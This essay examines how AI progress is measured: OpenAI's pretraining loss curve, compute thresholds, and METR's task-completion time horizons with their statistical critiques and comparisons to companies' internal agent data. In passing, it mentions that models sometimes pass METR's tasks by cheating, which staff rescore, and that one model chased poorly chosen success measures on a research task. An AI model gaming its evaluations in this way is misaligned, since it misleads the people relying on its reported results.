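In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's data, leaving out an unreleased internal one, with two straight lines that meet at a bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

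Any speed-up is surprising given the scaling laws that Weng (2026) describes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*. Loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow, but it follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same percentage. If that percentage is ten, three tenfold increases take the loss from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, and each drop is smaller than the last. If compute grows steadily, the curve should therefore flatten. If it steepens instead, compute grew faster, the methods improved, or the measurement changed. Raschka wishes the chart had training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the first two explanations.

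A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the bend in OpenAI's curve reflects the company catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Anthropic's curve gives this explanation some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's stayed rather flat. If OpenAI is catching up, its curve should flatten again once the backlog of ideas runs out, whereas it should stay steep if AI is speeding up the research itself. The next year of data could distinguish between these explanations.

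### One company's loss on its own code

The test text is a fixed sample from OpenAI's private codebase, kept out of training. Keeping it private protects it from leaking into anyone's training data. Loss also can't saturate the way a test does when models answer everything correctly. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete. But outsiders can't see the text or run the raw models on it.

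Loss depends on details that have nothing to do with ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a model has a total loss of 225 on a passage of 250 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before. Reporting loss per character would avoid this. The sample is also small, as OpenAI admits, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artifact. The published numbers also can't rule out an effect of the training mix, since a model trained on more code should get better at predicting code without getting equally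 better at everything else.

The larger problem is what loss omits. After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's curve and pointing out that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his examples, which set loss against a capability index:

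| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but comes third on the index. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Someone tracking AI by loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI made little progress between 2023 and late 2025. Conversely, the loss trend bends in early 2026, but Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows no matching bend. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that using them better raises test scores without changing loss.

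So OpenAI's record covers one stage of the work at one company well, but it can't yet serve as a public series on AI progress. Skeptics will surely notice that OpenAI published it only after the line had turned sharply downward. Anthropic's curve isn't enough to check it, because each company tests on its own code and only the slopes are comparable. A better version would need an outside body to collect fresh text every year, keep it secret until testing ended, and run it through several companies' raw models, reporting loss per character. That seems feasible if the companies allow access.

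### From operations to danger

Input series do have advantages in an argument with skeptics. An operation or a megawatt means the same thing at any point on the scale, unlike a point on a test. Several kinds of evidence cover the same quantity, so a satellite image may contradict a false figure in a company's accounts. Developers also can't improve a chip count by training a model to do well on it. Companies may have other reasons to misstate the numbers, especially once a law attaches duties to a threshold, but they would have to hide physical things to do so.

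A computing operation achieves more each year as methods improve, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide released in 2026 warms the planet about as much as a ton released in 2020. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, 10^26 operations will do as much in two years as 9 × 10^26 do today. McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms, that compute therefore tracks the frontier less well than people expected, and that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic now suggests a threshold of 10^25. backslashN concludes that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may fail because dangerous models won't need large clusters for much longer.

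All of this is hard to correct for because companies usually keep their training compute confidential for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that releasing even this rough figure had a downside. The disclosures of late 2026 are welcome, but the companies chose what to disclose and when.

Suppose, though, that every company published everything. People would still need a way to get from compute to danger, and here the comparison with climate is least flattering. Climate scientists have a number called climate sensitivity, the warming to expect eventually if carbon dioxide doubles. The UN's climate panel puts it at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4. Because each doubling adds about the same warming, anyone can do the sum:

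eventual warming ≈ sensitivity × log₂(concentration now ÷ concentration before)

A rise from 280 parts per million to 432 is about 0.63 of a doubling. That implies about 1.9 °C of warming from carbon dioxide alone once the oceans have finished warming, with a likely range of 1.6 to 2.5 °C. The range is wide and scientists have argued about it for decades, but they agree on which quantity they are trying to estimate.

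No one can say how much each doubling of compute changes the probability of a specified harm. Scaling laws connect compute to loss for a given method, but the link from loss to capabilities is vague. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said in a remark quoted by thezvi that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say in hindsight that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76. According to overfeed.news, it also expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but it doesn't specify what they are, so a skeptic couldn't hold OpenAI to the prediction. Whether a capability leads to actual harm depends on who has the model, what they want and what defenses they meet, and chip and loss data don't measure any of those.

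A skeptic can therefore accept every input series and still think AI is safe. These series can establish only whether computing power is still building up, and how fast. Finding out what the resulting models can do requires testing them on tasks.

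## Task-completion time horizons

METR's time horizons come from such tests. They are measured in human working time, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The scale suits a trend series because it has no upper limit. Once models solve all the tasks that take people up to an hour, METR can in principle add tasks that take people a day. Minutes and hours are also easy for outsiders to understand, but how reliable the number is depends on how METR produces it.

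### From tasks to a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest take about 30 hours. A program scores every task.

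METR then paid professionals to do the tasks and timed them. The professionals had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. Researchers estimated the human time for the 21 tasks that had no measured time.

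Each AI model gets the same instructions inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it through a task. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task, while METR now runs each model six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Every run counts as a success or a failure. Staff also look for runs in which the model passed by cheating, and rescore them where necessary.

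For each model, METR then fits a curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. For a given β, α is higher for a more capable model. β is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time for a task doubles. A program finds the α and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task with no close variants.

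The 50% horizon is the human time at which the odds of success are even, so the log-odds are zero. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. To reach those odds, tasks must be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter, or about a fifth as long, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same calculation puts the model's 20% horizon at about five hours and its 99% horizon at about 18 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

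Finally, METR plots the logarithms of frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so they don't force the horizons to grow over time.

### What the percentages mean

A model's 50% horizon depends partly on which tasks it can do and partly on how reliably it does them. A horizon of two hours could mean that a model always solves half of all two-hour tasks and never solves the rest, or that it solves each of them half the time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, fell between these extremes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

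An 80% horizon sounds more useful than a 50% horizon to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days rather than 207. The similar doubling times are not independent confirmation of the trend, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable parameters, as METR's Thomas Kwa explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). If a model gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, the curve may tilt and lower its 80% horizon.

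*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, by METR's Alexander Barry (2026), shows the same problem. Barry changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there greatly worsen its fit, and the fitting program flattens the whole curve to accommodate them. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

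People who have studied the data closely also disagree about the 80% horizons. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's were roughly ten times too long. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Moss calculated that it was under one minute for a randomly chosen task, once he allowed for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar statistical model had given 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that the two analyses differed in how they treated tasks whose human completion times are only estimates. Until someone resolves this disagreement, the 80% horizon is a poor measure to show skeptics.

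### Results since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, over that period. They drew random samples of the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculated the trend each time, and 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days. They noticed that o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that the trend might have sped up.

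METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the task set and gave a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. METR didn't retest models from before 2023, so this figure and the earlier estimate cover different periods as well as different tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed soon afterward, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The suite had few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 was close to completing all of them. By May, METR's page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

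METR released a longer set of tasks on 20 November 2026, with a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the second half of the report's title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to The Information's reporting as summarized in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

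| METR's results | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year | A leading model's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper (March 2025, later extended to o3) | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days (166 to 240) | 3.4-fold | o3: about 110 minutes |
| Revision of January 2026 | Since 2023 | About 131 days | 6.9-fold | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Update of November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months | Tenfold | GPT-6 Astra: about a work week |

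The later readings allow a crude test of the earlier trends. The November update came 583 days after o3's release. If o3's 110-minute time horizon had doubled every 207 days, leading models would have reached about 13 hours by then. Doubling every 131 days would have brought them to about 40 hours. The comparison ignores the change in tasks and starts from a model that was already above the trend line. Still, METR published the 131-day figure ten months before the November result, so the result could have contradicted it.

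Cotra did worse with an explicit forecast. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend would have implied a little under 20 hours. A work week is at the upper end of Cotra's forecast, and a month of the year still remained.

### Errors in the human times

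All of this depends on how long the tasks take people, which METR doesn't know very precisely. Barry compared different people's times on the same tasks and found that about 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. Where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. The estimates matter most for the longest tasks, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January revision that take eight hours or more. Measuring long tasks is expensive, since several experts have to be paid for a task of, say, 20 hours and some of them will fail.

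This noise tends to make the best models' horizons too long. A task at the top of the list is probably there partly because someone overestimated its length, so the longest tasks tend to be shorter than they look. To gauge the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate them without noise. This lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by more than a third. Barry stresses that the method is rough, because adding noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

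Other choices change the result by similar amounts:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

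The estimate drops on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of public research-engineering tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Leaving out a few tasks can lower the headline number by 40%. Every figure in the table is inside the published interval, though the last one is barely inside, so Barry is probably right that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve.

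All four changes lower the estimate, but accounting for failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises it. In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, and only 286 succeeded. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR's calculation uses only the people who finished, who were presumably faster. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking the failures into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

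That re-analysis, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, is the most direct test so far of how much the human times matter. METR treats each human time as a known number, but ErnestScribbler treated it as uncertain and carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and then to the doubling time. This made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. ErnestScribbler also asked what would happen if the people METR had timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as one professional typically differs from another. Every horizon would then be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might really be five hours or 28. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

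Outsiders could do this work because METR publishes its results and its analysis code, which most benchmark makers don't do. It also dates its corrections. On 3 March 2026, for example, it removed a term in its fitting program that had made every curve slightly too flat, and recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. But METR's public files give only an average time for each task, not the individual attempts, so Moss had to treat the averages as exact and thinks the resulting intervals are too narrow.

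### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same amount of progress as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Testing whether the two are equal requires a measure of how hard tasks are for AI that isn't based on how long the tasks take people.

Item-response models provide one. They come from educational testing, where an examiner may know neither how able the students are nor how hard the questions are. The model estimates both at once from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If only the strongest students get a question right, it must be hard, and students who get hard questions right must be strong. For AI, the formula is

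log-odds of success = ability of the AI − β × difficulty of the task

METR's method is similar, but it sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, rather than estimating difficulty from AIs' results.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. They related this difficulty to human time using a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Their only restriction was that difficulty could never fall as human time rose. METR had already tried fitting a separate spline for each AI, with no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one spline for all the AIs, which gave them much more data per curve.

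Their spline is mostly close to a straight line, as METR assumed. But it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. An AI with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly more likely to succeed at tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon. So the tenfold rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two look identical on METR's chart.

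Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by hiding some families of tasks, fitting their models to the rest and predicting the hidden results. Their models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, though for most individual AIs the difference was within the margin of error. The gains were mainly for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same results. The flat stretch is therefore a good reason to distrust claims about how fast AI was improving around 2023, but only a weak reason to doubt the recent results.

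Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the AIs' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to minutes. After they shifted and stretched the scale to fit, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be exact agreement). METR's straight-line assumption seems to have accidentally made its horizons a very good measure of overall ability on these tasks, even though they aren't quite the human times they are supposed to be.

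This partly supports the idea that equal multiples of the time horizon mean equal progress. If the slope β is the same for every AI, each doubling of METR's horizon adds β to the log-odds of success on every task. With a β of 0.6, that multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, whether the task takes a minute or a day. "Equal progress" then has a definite meaning, though only for tasks like METR's. Lewis would still reasonably object that nobody has shown that multiplying the odds by 1.8 is always the same gain in capability.

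Nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data that Nguyen and Fithian used. If there is another flat stretch, a small improvement in models could raise horizons from a week to a month and alarm people needlessly. In a steep stretch, horizons would stall even while models kept getting better.

### Exponential growth and its rivals

METR fits an exponential because, for models from 2019 to March 2025, it matches the record much better than either a horizon that grows by a fixed number of minutes each year or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. METR didn't adopt an S-shaped curve, which starts out exponential and later levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Without one, tiny changes in the data would put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. That is a good reason not to forecast with an S-curve, but it doesn't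 rule out a ceiling.

The exponential shape is also partly due to the choice of scale. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale of task length, with about as many between one and four minutes as between one and four hours. Models' overall scores have risen fairly steadily, which on this scale means exponential growth in minutes. An equally accurate chart of the percentage of tasks solved would look more like a straight line.

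Moss fitted four versions of an item-response model to the January 2026 data. Ability rises steadily over time in one version, accelerates in two, and levels off in the fourth. Steadily rising ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, and Moss estimated that in that version they double every 4.3 months, in line with METR's estimate. All four versions fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. If ability rises steadily, horizons reach 125 years of human work, which some forecasters associate with fully automated coding, in about July 2032. In one of the accelerating versions, they reach that level in December 2029. In the version that levels off, they almost never reach even a month.

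A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out the oldest models and that an exponential or slightly faster curve would fit the record since 2019 better. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well. All four fitted poorly around a visible kink in the record, roughly where the January data begin. A single burst of acceleration followed by a new steady rate would produce a similar kink, and the early part of continuous acceleration might too.

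Other data support some kind of speed-up. Epoch AI looked for breaks in the trends of several capability measures. It found acceleration in three but not in a fourth, which had too little early data for a strong test. The three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

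The November figure of 3.6 months doesn't settle the matter either. It is just below the range of 3.7 to 5.1 months that Moss gave for steady growth, and METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. From 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would grow to about 280 hours in a year if it doubled every 131 days, and to about 400 if it doubled every 3.6 months. With intervals anything like the one for Opus 4.6, a single reading couldn't distinguish between these rates. It would have a better chance of detecting a return to the old seven-month pace, which would give only about 140 hours. A skeptic who expects a slowdown could reasonably bet on that number.

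### The level and the slope

The slope of the trend is more reliable than its level, mainly because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, errors in the horizons tend to affect all models together. If METR happened to pick easy tasks at a given length, every model would look better than it should, and the line would move up without getting steeper. An error in all the human times would also shift the line without changing its slope. Even an error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would change the date at which models reach any given horizon by about five months.

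This protection covers only errors that are the same size for short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a likely exception when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated completion times. On their own tasks, horizons for models released in 2024 doubled every 143 days, but on SWE-bench Verified they doubled about every 70 days. One likely reason is that the SWE-bench estimates are too low, especially for the easier problems, which would make earlier models' horizons too short and the measured growth since then too fast.

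The definition of the horizon matters even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) proposes defining it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The proposal has some appeal, because people don't succeed every time either. But this horizon is the point where the human and AI success curves cross, and when the two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one moves that point a long way. METR's version is less ambitious and probably a better basis for a public record.

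The doubling time has held up well against several independent attempts to change it, provided the tasks, the definition and the starting year stay fixed. A skeptic can accept that horizons on tasks like these have roughly tripled each year since 2019, and have grown faster lately, without believing that any particular model can do a week's work. Anyone who cites a week-long horizon should give an uncertainty interval with it.

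ErnestScribbler points to one error that could still change the slope. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures imply. The newest models' horizons would then be understated relative to those of older models, and the true growth would be faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release data on who attempted which tasks, which would make it possible to test this.

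## Whether time horizons track real work

Few people cite the time-horizon chart because they care about METR's task set. They cite it as evidence that AI will soon work alone for weeks or months at a time, and that this is dangerous. To get from the chart to that conclusion, someone has to accept at least four premises:

- An AI that can do METR's ten-hour tasks can also do the ten-hour tasks that programmers get at work.
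- The ability extends beyond programming, including to work that no program can grade.
- An AI that can do a job will do it without people stepping in to help.
- AI that works for longer on its own is more likely to cause serious harm.

The chart can still be a useful trend series if the first three are partly false. Suppose AI could only ever handle real tasks a tenth as long as METR's. The chart would overstate what AI can do today, but each doubling on it would still mean a doubling in the length of real tasks AI can handle. Real work would lag the chart by about 14 months if horizons double every 131 days. The trend would be misleading only if that ratio changed over time.

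### Tidy tasks and newcomers

METR admits that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Each is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues listed further differences: the AI doesn't have to deal with other agents, a single mistake usually doesn't ruin the job, resources are rarely scarce, and little changes unless the AI changes it. They broke these differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes people a minute or more. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

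Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) argued that METR's headline result should have been the low success rate on messier tasks, because those tasks are more realistic. That rate would have been a useful second line on the chart. But the models in that analysis are now at least a year and a half old, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show whether performance on messy tasks is catching up. If the messier tasks also tend to be longer, the low rate partly reflects their length.

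METR later found that success rates drop substantially when it scores an AI's work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

The human times have a similar problem, because METR's contractors are new to each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. On real issues from METR's own codebase, the staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours might therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and two hours. Which time matters depends on whether the AI would replace a freelancer or an experienced employee.

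### Witkin's case against the trend

Witkin thinks the chart cannot be fixed. Some of the tasks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families Witkin identified in METR's main source of tasks, 11 had published solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR also paid its contractors by the hour, which rewards slowness. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task got one. It recruited contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts per task.

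Witkin rejects the usual defense that such errors leave the doubling time unchanged, arguing that the errors probably grow with task length. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might need only one hour for a task that takes others ten. If so, time horizons are overstated more for the newest models than for older ones, and the real trend is slower.

If specialists were no faster than METR's contractors on one-minute tasks but ten times faster on ten-hour tasks, with their advantage growing smoothly in between, the long-run doubling time would be about eleven months instead of seven. Growth would be noticeably slower but still exponential.

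Some of Witkin's evidence suggests an error in the other direction. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the human times for short tasks much more than for long ones. Correcting for it would shorten the early models' horizons and make the trend steeper. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, as ErnestScribbler worries, the true trend would also be steeper. Nobody can say which effect is largest until METR releases more information about who attempted which tasks.

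Witkin also complained that METR's uncertainty intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, and predicted that including it would make the intervals enormous. ErnestScribbler has since included it, and the intervals grew by 14%. This counts fairly clearly against Witkin's prediction, although the calculation relies on how much METR's contractors differ from one another, so it can't detect a bias they all share.

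METR didn't comment on Witkin's article before it came out. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip notes that one of the original paper's authors has explained why the central findings withstand criticism of the method. On its website, METR already concedes many of the facts, including that its human times are probably too long. The dispute is mostly about what follows from them. One reader told Witkin that the useful question is how much the chart should change people's views, and asked for testable predictions. Witkin had in effect predicted that people paid differently would finish the same tasks sooner. METR or anyone else could test this by paying a second group a fixed fee.

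### Other fields, and work that needs judgment

The same reader pointed out that some critics had expected the exponential trend to hold only in software engineering, and that METR's later work seems to contradict them. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between a minute and a work week. So the published horizon doesn't represent AI in general, even if its growth rate turns out to be fairly typical.

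Models improve unevenly partly because reinforcement learning is easier to apply to work that a computer can check than to work like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes months to show. Automatically scored tasks therefore cover the kind of work at which models should be improving fastest.

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks of the other kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That is probably too strong, since in the same account METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline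 above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Kapoor said a fuller understanding needs much more research. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A grade of "borderline" depends on the grader, and graders' standards can drift. METR could reduce that problem by mixing old submissions with new ones and hiding which model wrote each one.

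METR's tests of individual models show the same unevenness. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. After testing Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Both judgments could easily be right, but the time-horizon chart would reflect only the first.

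### What OpenAI and Google see at work

Researchers at AI companies now give agents so much work that the companies can count how often the agents succeed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (November 2026) used such counts to argue that benchmark time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam calculated that, for the same models at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

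Naam also compared the internal figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September, which raised the ratios to 133 and 177. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure it.

Some or all of the 33-fold gap may come from OpenAI and METR measuring different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains the company's method, which differs from METR's in almost every respect.

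| | METR's tests | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set that METR wrote or chose | Whatever researchers ask coding agents to do |
| Human time | Mostly measured, on people new to the task | Estimated |
| Who decides on success | A program, with staff checking for cheating | An AI classifier; OpenAI leaves out uncertain cases |
| Human help during the task | None | At least one intervention in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks |

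Differences in whose time is measured could explain much of the gap. OpenAI doesn't specify whose time it estimates. If it means its own experienced researchers, its estimates are similar to times for METR's maintainers, who were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. Converting to contractors' time would cut a ratio of 33 to roughly two to seven.

Real work also includes impossible requests, such as a researcher's badly posed question that nobody corrects, whereas METR repairs tasks that turn out to be broken. If one request in eight is impossible, an agent that succeeds at 90% of feasible half-hour tasks succeeds at only 79% of all half-hour tasks. With a success curve like the one in the earlier example (a β of 0.6), its 80% horizon falls from about 77 minutes to 25, while its 50% horizon falls only from about 6.3 hours to 4.5. Naam's addendum discusses the objection about impossible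 tasks, which is especially strong for a comparison at 80%. METR's 80% horizons are also disputed. If Moss is right that they are ten times too long, most of the 33-fold gap comes from an error in METR's curve rather than a difference between tests and work.

The roughness of the conversion from Epoch's index is a weaker objection. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon when the index was launched. A 33-fold error would correspond to about 25 points, more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. It would be surprising if the conversion were off by that much.

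Looking at 50% success avoids some of these problems. The main result of OpenAI's November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), was that agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two hours, whereas METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week. If OpenAI's researchers were mostly using models of that class, the gap is still around twentyfold.

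Naam is right that nobody should assume a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. The ratio of 33 is much less solid, because it combines the difficulty of real work with differences in whose time was counted and how success was defined. The Google ratio, which Naam takes from the model card (the developer's published description) for Gemini 4 Argon, needs the same checks before anyone relies on it.

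### Whether the gap is growing

Even a 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings, or 22 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Someone who thought AI would automate a job in 2028 might have to change the forecast to 2030. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. Naam found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the chart doesn't track even the trend in real work.

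Four months is a short record, however, and the tasks changed during it. OpenAI had already reported in September that its researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the agents improved. Such a change can lower the overall success rate even if the agents get no worse at any kind of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they then grew more ambitious and made 70% of their requests about inference code, it would fall to 41%. Sorting tasks by length helps a little, but two-hour tasks can also get harder.

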